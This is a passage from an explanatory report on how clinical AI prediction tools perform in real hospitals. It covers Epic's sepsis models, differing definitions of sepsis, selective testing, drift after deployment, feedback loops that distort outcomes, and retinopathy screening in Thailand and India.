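A model's accuracy can also vary between hospitals in the same network. A 2023 study led by Patrick Lyons tested version 1 of the Epic sepsis model on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine networked hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in patients who are already very ill.

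Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the figures for each hospital for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so even the highest was below Epic's range. In the two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs, 0.54 and 0.56, about 12% of encounters involved sepsis, compared with 4% to 8% in the other seven. Without those two, the link between the sepsis rate and the AUROC nearly disappears, so it is hard to tell whether a high sepsis rate affects the AUROC in general or those two hospitals were unusual in some other way.

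The review covers 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, published between 2018 and August 2025. It pooled results for five of them:

| Epic tool | Pooled AUROC in outside tests (margin of error) | AUROC reported by Epic |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (intensive care or death) | 0.79 (0.76 to 0.80) | 0.80 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.65 (0.61 to 0.70) | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 (0.68 to 0.73) | 0.73 |
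| End-of-life care | 0.76 (0.67 to 0.83) | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 (0.54 to 0.68) | 0.77 |

All five tools did worse than Epic had reported, but the deterioration tool's AUROC was only 0.01 lower. The pooled readmission result makes that tool look worse than it is for ordinary inpatients, because the pool includes a study of cancer patients and one of people receiving intravenous antibiotics at home. When three Duke hospitals tested the tool on ordinary inpatients, its AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.76.

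The pooled sepsis figure also has a narrow basis, despite covering 922,754 encounters. It comes from three studies, with nine of its 11 results from Lyons's network and the other two from Michigan. Patel and colleagues used Kamran's figure of 0.62, but they could have used 0.87 or 0.53 from the same patients. They didn't include the study that found 0.83 using diagnosis codes.

Patel and colleagues also caution that results varied so much between sites that an average can't predict performance at any particular hospital, that few studies reported calibration, and that researchers may have left disappointing results unpublished. The reviewers work at Northwell Health in New York and at academic institutions, and none lists an affiliation with Epic.

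Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a spokesperson says that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own data and that researchers have validated it independently. This is a reasonable defence of the new model, but Wong, Currey and colleagues report that in August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1, while 95 were using version 2.

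### The version that hospitals retrain

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. Dutta and colleagues explain that it learns to predict a different target, Sepsis-3, a research definition that combines a suspected infection with signs of failing organs.

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems that had each retrained it before switching it on. They excluded scores that came after a patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model flagged 60% of the sepsis cases included in the test.

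| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

On the same patients, version 1 had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84 and did worse than version 2 at every site. This comparison is much fairer than comparing version 2's 0.92 with version 1's 0.63 from 2021, which came from patients admitted to hospital. The new study also included people sent home from the emergency department, many of whom would have been easy to recognise as low-risk. Even so, the study can't show whether the improvement came from retraining, the new type of model or the new target, because no site ran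 version 2 without retraining it.

Version 2 also did well before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. Its AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Among the patients it correctly flagged, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the doctors, depending on the site.

The last row of the table shows how a laboratory's routine can limit a model. Version 2's scores are unreliable during a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available, so Epic advises hospitals to ignore them. The study left out patients who developed sepsis during that hour without a blood count. Counting them as missed lowers the share of sepsis cases caught from 60% to about 42% in Michigan and 54% at Emory. A hospital could catch more of these patients by drawing and processing blood faster,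 without changing the model.

Long stays also make false alarms more likely, because each new score is another chance of one. The typical patient had 93 scores in Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth. If each score had an independent 0.2% chance of crossing the threshold by mistake, 17% of patients with 93 scores would have at least one false alarm, compared with 2% of those with 11. Real scores aren't independent, since one high score tends to follow another, but the larger number of scores may partly explain why the system raised more false alarms in Michigan.

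Judging the model only by patient misses some of the burden that alerts place on staff. Wong, Currey and colleagues also judged each score separately, by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. On that measure, staff would have to respond to or silence between 21 and 35 alerts for each correct one. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises the many studies that judge such models only by patient.

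The alerts were live during the study, so they could affect which patients were recorded as having sepsis. Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected if doctors take a culture and give antibiotics. If a doctor does both because of an alert, but the patient's kidneys are failing for some other reason, the record may show sepsis and make the alert look correct. The researchers think this had little effect, because the recorded sepsis rate didn't rise and staff had already been getting alerts from version 1.

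The study didn't measure whether version 2 saved lives. Most of its authors work for the health systems they studied, and none lists an affiliation with Epic. That separation from Epic is useful because the researchers got the company's own results for version 2 in an online meeting with two of its people. In those results, the AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites, which is close to what the study found in Michigan and Oregon and lower than what it found at its other two sites.

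### One system under three definitions

Dutta and colleagues trained version 2 on earlier patients at the Mass General Brigham hospitals, then ran it silently on 198,494 visits there in 2024. They checked its predictions against three definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1, in a form computers can apply | Reporting hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
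| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Changing the definition moved the AUROC by up to 0.09 with the same patients and the same model. Models typically lose less than that at a new site. Two hospitals that use different definitions could easily conclude that a model works better at one of them when it works equally well at both.

Definitions of sepsis differ partly because they serve different purposes. The Adult Sepsis Event requires sustained treatment with antibiotics, which helps exclude patients whom doctors only briefly suspected of infection. Sepsis-3 accepts a broader range of suspected infections. A hospital has to decide which patients it wants to find before it can judge the model.

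Dutta and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when they counted only scores from before doctors recognised sepsis, but this seems too favourable. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, excluding scores after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Another measure, which reflects how many alerts are correct, improved, so the exclusion may have changed the mix of patients as well as the timing. Version 2 seems to rely less on doctors' suspicions than version 1 did, but it may still rely on them.

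A change of definition can also mislead people about whether an alert helps patients. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after staff began receiving alerts from Epic's model. The study identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alerts led doctors to diagnose milder cases, the death rate among patients with a sepsis code would have fallen even without any improvement in treatment.

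### Patients whom nobody tested

Sepsis-3 misses patients with sepsis who never had a culture taken or received antibiotics. This is an example of selective labels, where researchers know the outcome only for patients whom doctors chose to test or treat. A model trained on those patients can be badly wrong about everyone else.

In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied this in acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Some forms change the electrocardiogram (ECG), while others may leave it looking normal. To confirm which arteries are blocked, doctors have to pass a thin tube into them (catheterisation), which they do only for selected patients.

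A doctor who catheterises someone with a normal ECG must have another reason, such as worrying symptoms or a blood test result, but the model is given only the ECG. In a hypothetical example using the testing rules from the researchers' simulation, 1,000 patients have a normal ECG, and 100 of them have heart disease that the ECG can't show.

| Patients with a normal ECG | Number | Ill | Share ill |
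|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 204 | 88 | 43% |
| Not tested | 796 | 57 | 7% |

Doctors test about 82 of the 100 because of their symptoms, and about 122 of the other 900. A few patients in the table also have the kind of disease that normally shows on an ECG. Doctors test 90% of patients with a strongly abnormal ECG, whatever their symptoms, and about 41.5% of these patients are ill, whether tested or not.

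A model trained on tested patients therefore learns that a normal ECG means a slightly higher risk than an abnormal one (43% compared with 41.5%). Among untested patients, those with an abnormal ECG are really about six times as likely to be ill. The distortion comes from the testing decision:

odds of hidden disease among tested patients = overall odds × (chance of a test with hidden disease / chance of a test without it)

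For patients with a normal ECG, the overall odds are 0.11 and the two chances are 81.5% and 13.5%. Among those who are tested, the odds are 0.67, so 40% have hidden disease, compared with 10% of all patients with a normal ECG. More data wouldn't help, because the model already describes the tested patients correctly. In the researchers' simulation, when testing was fully selective, the ranking of untested patients became worse than chance once hidden disease made up about 35% to 40% of cases. A score trained only on disease that the ECG can show stayed better than chance.

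The team then looked for the same failure in real patients. It trained three large ECG models to predict which patients would have a blocked artery opened or bypassed within ten days, using data from people who had undergone catheterisation after visiting the emergency department at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The models' AUROCs were between 0.740 and 0.770 for similar patients. The team also tested how well the models predicted major heart problems or death within 30 days among 42,671 patients at the same hospital who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test. In this group, the AUROCs were between 0.381 and 0.478, so patients with higher scores tended to have fewer of these outcomes.

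That comparison also changes the outcome from a procedure to a major heart problem, because nobody knows which untested patients had blocked arteries. Some may have died of something else, and others may have been too frail for catheterisation. To look more closely at the role of the diagnosis, the team trained separate models on 13,589 patients who had catheterisation in Chongqing, China, and applied them to the untested patients in Boston.

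| Diagnosis the model learned to predict | AUROC in untested patients |
|---|---|
| Heart attack with a completely blocked artery | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with the classic ECG pattern (STEMI) | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that pattern (NSTEMI) | 0.680 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina (reduced blood flow without a heart attack) | 0.310 |

The pattern largely fits the theory. The models for heart attacks still worked after moving from China to the United States, while the model for unstable angina, which may not affect the ECG, ranked patients backwards. The NSTEMI result fits less well, because the team had listed NSTEMI among the conditions that an ECG may not show clearly.

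Part of the result for unstable angina may have a simpler cause. About 15% of the patients in Chongqing had had a heart attack, and the model had to distinguish unstable angina from those cases as well as from healthier hearts. It could have done so partly by treating signs of a heart attack as evidence against unstable angina, and it would then have given low scores to dangerous ECGs even if doctors had tested everyone.

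Correcting for selective testing requires information about why doctors tested some patients and not others. In the simulation, giving more weight to tested patients whose ECGs resembled those of untested patients didn't prevent the reversal. The correction worked when the weights also took into account the symptoms and other findings that had influenced the doctors. If a hospital doesn't record that information, nobody can calculate those weights.

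### The same diagnosis code at different hospitals

Many models learn from diagnosis codes, which hospitals enter for billing and record-keeping, and a few wrong codes can matter a great deal. In *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011) used a simple method to identify patients with pneumonia from their records and compared the results with a carefully checked study. The results were close overall, but errors in a minority of cases substantially changed the calculated death rate.

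The same code can also mean different things in different places. A specialist might record dementia after brain scans and memory tests, while a doctor in a busy emergency department might enter the same code after a short conversation. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (2025) reports that codes for unspecified dementia appeared in over 75% of dementia hospitalisations in Medicare claims from more than 3,000 US counties. Some patients first received a specific code, such as one for Alzheimer's disease, and then a vaguer one at later visits.

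Counties with more rural residents, more people on Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) or more Black or Hispanic patients with dementia tended to differ more from the national coding pattern. The hospital's researchers suggest that models trained at large academic centres may therefore do worse in these counties. This is plausible, but they didn't test a clinical model there. Vague codes dominate nationally, so a county could also differ because its doctors code dementia more precisely, not because they make more errors.

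The team proposes adjusting each prediction by a score for the quality of the patient's records, which depends on such things as how specific and consistent the codes are:

adjusted risk = original risk × [1 + α × (patient's quality score − average score) / average score]

α sets the strength of the adjustment, and the team chose 2.5 for dementia. The method improved predictions for all six conditions tested, but only in artificial records. In real records, it could do harm. If a patient's quality score is 20% below average, the formula halves the predicted risk, for example from 30% to 15%. A person with undiagnosed dementia whose only records come from hurried emergency visits would then look healthier because of poor record-keeping.

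## What goes wrong after the system is switched on?

A clinical AI system can lose accuracy even at the hospital where it passed its tests. The model usually stays the same after staff start using it, but the hospital's laboratories, software, treatments and patients change. Dataset shift that develops over time at one site is called drift.

### How a hospital changes around a fixed model

A model that scores patients during their stay can use only what is in the record at that moment. Suppose a patient's vital signs indicate an 8% risk of sepsis, and a high lactate result would multiply the odds by five, raising the risk to 30%. The hospital then moves its laboratory to another building, and results take three hours instead of one. Until the result arrives, the model uses a normal value in its place and shows 8%. If the alert threshold is 20%, the warning now comes two hours later than before.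 Anyone who later checked the model against the completed record would find nothing wrong, because that record includes the lactate result.

A software upgrade can cut a model off from data that the hospital still collects. If the new software stores blood pressure under a different name, a model set up to read the old name gets no readings. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston changed its intensive-care record software in 2008, and a 2019 study by Nestor and colleagues found that the AUROC of models tested on its data dropped sharply that year. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) matched the old names to the new ones before training their own models on data from the same hospital, and saw no sharp drop. Most of the earlier loss probably came from the change of names, not from sicker patients or different care.

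New routines can change what an entry means. If a hospital adds a lactate test to its fever order set (a bundle of tests a doctor can order with one click), this causes the same problem as moving the model to a hospital with different rules for ordering the test.

A disease's death rate can change too. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) tracked sepsis at five Massachusetts hospitals from March 2020 to November 2022 in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*. Between the first and last quarters of the study, the death rate in sepsis associated with Covid-19 fell from 33.4% to 14.9%, while in presumed bacterial sepsis it stayed at about 14.5%. A model that had correctly learned the early death rate for Covid-associated sepsis would have predicted more than twice the real risk by the end. Vaccines, treatments and the virus all changed over that period, so the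 fall can't be credited to any one of them.

Data alone may not show which kind of change has happened. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service whose records show less activity. Customers may be listening less, or a fault may have cut the link between customers and their listening records. In a hospital, a fall in the number of high lactate results could mean healthier patients or a broken connection to the laboratory. The model might need recalibrating if patients are healthier, but a broken connection needs repairing, and retraining on the faulty records would build the fault into the model.

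Leest and colleagues tested how much a wrong guess about the cause matters. One standard method estimates a model's current performance by assuming that the population has changed. When that was true, its estimate of the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.16 when the real cause was a failed link. The faults were simulated in customer data, so these figures don't carry over to hospitals, but the cause is ambiguous there too.

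### Four unchanged systems over two years

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their alert thresholds. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. Each cell in the table gives the results from validation, the first six months of use and the period after that.

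| System | What it predicts | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B | Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
| C | A diagnosis in specialist outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
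| D | A bad outcome within 30 days of a CT or MRI scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

In its first six months, System A's AUROC fell by 0.01, which is within the margin of error, but its calibration slope fell by 0.13, which is well outside it. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed that the predicted risks were already too extreme. By the later period, the slope was 0.71. On its own, a slope of that size means that patients given a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of about 83%, and patients given 10% have an actual risk of about 17%.

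Calibration worsened before discrimination in Systems A and B, but Kopanitsa's conclusion that this happened consistently is doubtful for System D. After six months, System D's AUROC had already fallen by 0.03, while the fall in its calibration slope was still within the margin of error. A hospital that checked only calibration could have been slow to notice the decline in System D's AUROC, which eventually reached 0.07, the largest of the four.

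Kopanitsa also examined whether each system's calibration slope changed from period to period along with measures of the patients and the data supply.

| Association with the calibration slope | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More inputs missing | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Data arriving later | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Changes in which inputs were available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
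| Changes in how common the outcome was | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Changes in patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

A value of 0 means no association, and a more negative value means that the slope tended to be lower when the measure was higher. Missing data was clearly associated with the slope in all four systems, and late data in three. Chance could explain any association with demographics. When Kopanitsa pooled the systems, leaving out one at a time, the data-supply measures explained a further 21% to 28% of the variation in the slope, compared with 5% to 7% for the population measures.

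A causal link is plausible. In Systems A and B, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and forms that staff had not yet filled in. A busier ward or a slower laboratory would delay these entries, and a model that predicts deterioration within hours depends on them.

Still, the study shows only associations. Missing data rose over the two years while calibration fell, and any two things that change steadily over time will look related. If the periods were months, each system supplied at most 24 data points. The result for demographics may be weak because the mix of patients barely changed in two years, in which case the study provides little evidence about what happens when it does. Kopanitsa makes a similar point and warns against assuming that the losses would be the same size everywhere.

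Kopanitsa excluded systems whose owners had retrained them or changed their thresholds, so the results cover only systems that weren't updated in these ways. The four included systems are also anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether something else about them explains the decline.

Hospitals may learn of such a decline late, because they can't count errors until outcomes are known. That took one to three days for System A and two to eight weeks for System C.

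### Two German hospitals where the ranking held up

Other models have kept their discrimination for years. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury on older records from two German hospitals and tested them on later ones. The test years were 2018 to 2021 at Hospital M, a community hospital, and 2019 to 2021 at Hospital H, which specialises in heart disease and diabetes. No model's AUROC differed significantly between any two years. The sepsis model's AUROC went from 0.963 to 0.956 at Hospital M and from 0.974 to 0.984 at Hospital H.

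Calibration was less stable. At Hospital M, the higher predicted risks for sepsis and delirium drifted away from the observed rates, and the sepsis model at Hospital H showed a slight shift. The kidney injury models showed no shift. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suggest that this is because laboratory values define kidney injury, while the sepsis and delirium diagnoses came from discharge codes, which change with coding policy.

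Alerts also became more common at Hospital M. The sepsis model flagged 11.9% of patients in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021, although about 1.7% had sepsis in both years. Even if the model had flagged every patient with sepsis, the share of flagged patients who had it would have fallen from 14% to 10%. The rise in alerts began before the pandemic. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues link the rise to the growing number of observations in each record, but records also grew at Hospital H, where the sepsis alert rate stayed between 12.5% and 12.8%.

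The study nevertheless found no loss of clinical usefulness, which it measured by net benefit:

net benefit = [correct alerts − false alarms × t / (1 − t)] / number of patients

Here t is the alert threshold. Hospital M's threshold for sepsis was 2.67%, so one correct alert offsets about 36 false alarms in the net benefit calculation. Adding 53 false alarms per 1,000 patients therefore lowers net benefit as much as losing 1.5 correct alerts. Net benefit would barely have changed, but the nurses who had to answer the alerts might well have noticed the extra false alarms.

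This study tested something different from Kopanitsa's, so the two don't contradict each other. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues scored each patient at the end of the stay, when the results were in, so late data could have little effect on accuracy. They also ran the models on old records, where alerts couldn't influence treatment. Their results are good evidence that the relation between a full record and a diagnosis can stay stable for several years, but weak evidence about how a model performs during a stay, when many results are still missing. In an earlier comparison by the same team, the average AUROC was 0.948 on old records and 0.942 in live use, but those predictions were also made at discharge. Several of the researchers work for Dedalus HealthCare, a health software company.

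Longer studies have found both patterns. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a nine-year study of seven models for kidney injury, in which discrimination remained stable but calibration drifted. Models that predicted deaths in Maryland hospitals stayed useful for more than a year and then gradually declined. A study of British heart surgery from 2012 to 2019 found strong evidence that the performance of all kinds of risk models drifted.

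A company can update its language model without the hospital changing anything. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which researchers gave GPT-4, an older model from OpenAI, the same radiology exam questions several months apart. Its answers differed 25.5% of the time, though some would probably have differed even on the same day because language models' output is partly random.

### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of Covid-19

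An epidemic can cause as much drift in weeks as other causes do in years. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in four health systems, including the University of Michigan. They aligned the hospitals by the date of each one's first Covid patient, used the same threshold throughout, and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

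| | Three weeks before the first Covid patient | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average, but this can explain only part of the rise. If every patient who stayed away had been too healthy to trigger an alert, the same 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have given a rate of 14%. The rest of the rise came from additional alerts, as the total increased by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Two weeks later there were 1,504 alerts a day.

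Michigan had switched off the alerts three to four weeks after its first Covid patient because nurses complained that there were too many. The alert counts are consistent with the nurses' complaints about workload but don't show how many alerts were false, because Wong, Cao and colleagues didn't measure accuracy. More than a quarter of hospital patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the alerts were probably for patients in danger. The alerts may still have been of little use, because hospitals had built their response around bacterial sepsis and nurses already knew that their Covid patients were ill.

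Most of the larger hospitals had an increase, while results at the smaller ones varied. The German study found no surge during the pandemic, but it reported yearly rates, which would smooth out a surge lasting only a few weeks.

### When an alert changes the outcome it predicts

A useful alert leads staff to treat patients who would otherwise get worse. The treatment then changes the outcomes that the hospital uses to judge the alert.

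Suppose a system flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without extra treatment. Staff treat all 100, and the treatment prevents 20 of the 40 cases. The records now show 20 deteriorations among 100 alerts, so the alert looks 20% correct when it was really 40% correct. The 20 patients it helped most count as false alarms. In general:

recorded risk = risk without extra treatment × (1 − share of cases that the treatment prevents)

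The AUROC also falls. If the system left another 900 patients unflagged and 5% of them deteriorated, its AUROC, calculated only from who got an alert, would be 0.70 without the extra treatment and 0.61 with it. A hospital might switch the system off as a failure even though it had spared 20 patients from deteriorating.

Retraining can make things worse. A model trained on the new records estimates such patients' risk at 20%, because the records don't show what would have happened without the alert. If the threshold is 30%, the updated system stops flagging them. Staff then stop giving the extra treatment, and 40 in 100 deteriorate again. The pneumonia program that learned to treat asthma as a good sign made the same mistake, although doctors' own judgement, rather than a model's alerts, had protected those patients.

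Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, conclude that the better a model and its treatment work, the faster the model will seem to deteriorate. If the treatment in the example prevented 36 of the 40 cases, only 4% of the alerts would appear correct. Refitting the model is therefore not always the best response, and Lenert and colleagues recommend building the treatment into the model instead. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues also list this effect among the reasons no model stays validated, since its developers estimated the risks before anyone acted on them.

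### When a prediction makes itself true

Feedback can also hide harm when doctors withhold treatment because a model predicts a poor outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients whom radiotherapy helped.

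An example with invented numbers shows what happens to the AUROC. There are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and all of them get radiotherapy at first.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors, slow-growing | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Six-month survivors, fast-growing | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Total deaths | 100 | 120 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

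Twenty more patients die, yet the model appears to perform better than before. Using it has widened the gap in survival between the two groups, so it now separates them more clearly.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting, where the hospital used to treat everybody or nobody and the model divides patients into two groups. Whether a change in AUROC is good news then depends on how the hospital uses the model:

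| Treated before | Treated now | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Everybody | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everybody | Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

Most alert systems roughly resemble the first row, so a falling AUROC could be a sign of success. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, harmful use sometimes raised the AUROC by more than 0.1. The model's performance before the hospital used it made no difference to whether using it was harmful, so even an excellent external validation offers no protection.

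Checking calibration would have revealed a problem in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survived. But a calibration failure doesn't show whether using the model helped or harmed patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model in their setting is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts acting on it, using it has changed nobody's outcome, so it was useless for choosing treatment.

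Neither the table nor the proof applies exactly to real hospitals, which treat some patients and not others and use dozens of inputs. Stable calibration is still desirable in a model that only informs patients about their outlook.

### What retraining does to a self-fulfilling prediction

When a model's prediction leads a hospital to withhold treatment, retraining the model on the outcomes can strengthen its original error. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives an example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves ECMO for patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient doesn't get it and dies. When developers retrain the model, survival among transplant patients is even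 worse in the new records because doctors had refused them the machine.

Adam and colleagues used records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess to simulate repeatedly retraining a model that predicted whether patients would die. Whenever the model wrongly predicted that a survivor would die, the simulation assumed that doctors stopped trying to cure the patient, and it changed the recorded outcome to death. The team then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process, testing each version on unaltered records.

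When doctors always followed the model, its false alarms increased with each update. In one version of the experiment, the AUROC stayed about the same because the model still ranked patients in much the same order, even though the point at which it predicted death had moved. Updating the model each year gave better results than leaving it alone when there was no feedback, but with feedback, the model left unchanged since 1997 did better.

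Retraining only on the previous year's patients was among the worst ways to update the model, although Nestor and colleagues had found it the best way to cope with the 2008 software change. A model that adapts quickly to new conditions therefore also picks up its own past mistakes more quickly. Doctors who sometimes overruled the model slowed the damage.

Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis, and it is extreme. About 10% of the patients died, and the model began with false alarms for 20% of the survivors. In a group of 1,000, a single round would turn 180 of the 900 survivors into deaths, nearly tripling the death rate, and any intensive care unit would notice that increase. The simulation shows that the mechanism works, but not how fast it would work in a hospital where a wrong prediction only occasionally changes a patient's outcome.

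Field evidence is still scarce. Kopanitsa cites a 2026 report by Day and colleagues in *Clinical Chemistry*. Its title describes the discovery of a feedback loop in which an algorithm's success in clinical use had made it harder to retrain.

Feedback may also have contributed to the decline of Kopanitsa's own systems, though the study didn't examine this. System A predicted transfers to intensive care, and ward staff reviewed its warnings. A warning could prevent a transfer by prompting earlier treatment, or cause one by drawing attention to the patient. The recorded transfer rate appears to have stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, so the warnings probably didn't prevent a large share of transfers, unless patients were also getting sicker or other warnings caused additional transfers.

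## How do staff, patients and working conditions add errors?

A clinical AI system depends on people to take a photograph, type a note or describe a symptom, and then to act on its answer. Errors can enter at either step, even if the model is good and the patients resemble those in its training data.

One way to trace an error is to hold the input fixed. The model is at fault if the same photograph or message gets a wrong answer no matter who submits it. An error that goes away when someone dims the lights, speeds up the software or gives the nurse more time comes from the combination of model, user and setting.

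### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy can cause blindness if nobody catches it early. When Google first tried its screening software in Thai clinics, Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses already photographed patients' retinas, so software that could read the photographs on the spot seemed likely to save the specialists a lot of work.

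Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed the software in use at eleven clinics and interviewed the nurses for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The clinics were in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. The team studied how the system fitted into the nurses' work, so they didn't estimate how many cases of disease it missed.

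The software did not grade photographs below a set quality, and in these clinics it rejected more than a fifth of them. One reason was bright rooms, which make the pupil shrink, so less light reaches the retina and the photograph comes out dark. The nurses also had to send each photograph over the internet, and a slow connection delayed everyone waiting. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* mentions that patients could also face a rescheduled appointment, lost time and a journey.

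A rejected photograph isn't a wrong answer, so it doesn't count against the model's accuracy. It can still leave a patient undiagnosed:

undiagnosed cases = cases × [(1 − r) × (1 − sensitivity) + r × n]

Here r is the share of patients whose photographs the software rejects, and n is the share of those patients who never see a specialist. Suppose 100 patients have serious retinopathy, the software detects 95% of cases in the photographs it accepts, and it rejects the photographs of 20% of patients (r = 0.2). If 30% of the rejected patients never see a specialist (n = 0.3), ten cases go undiagnosed, four because the software missed them and six because it rejected the photographs. The published sensitivity of 95% would be correct, but it would account for only the first four.

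### What later screening programmes found

Later studies suggest that the software remains accurate in practice but that unusable photographs are still common. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022) followed 7,651 patients in Thailand's national programme from December 2018 to March 2020, and retina specialists checked every image. The system's accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%. The programme referred 31.5% of patients, some because they had poor vision or ungradable photographs. A comment, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), notes that slow internet and problems with cameras and their operators still had no validated solution.

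The largest deployment with published results is in India, where Google's system, now called ARDA, had screened more than 600,000 people. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared it with American ophthalmologists on photographs of 4,537 patients from 45 sites. For severe disease, its sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. It graded the few severe cases it missed as moderate, which was still enough for a referral.

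Those figures cover only photographs that were good enough to grade. The table compares the share of ungradable photographs in India with the shares at two kinds of clinic in another screening study, which The Hospitalist reported.

| Photographs | Ungradable |
|---|---|
| India, according to ARDA | 20.9% |
| India, according to the ophthalmologists | 13.1% |
| India, patients over 60, according to ARDA | 32.5% |
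| India, patients aged 60 or under, according to ARDA | 14.9% |
| Primary care, taken by medical assistants | 42.5% |
| Specialty clinics, taken by trained photographers | 14.5% |

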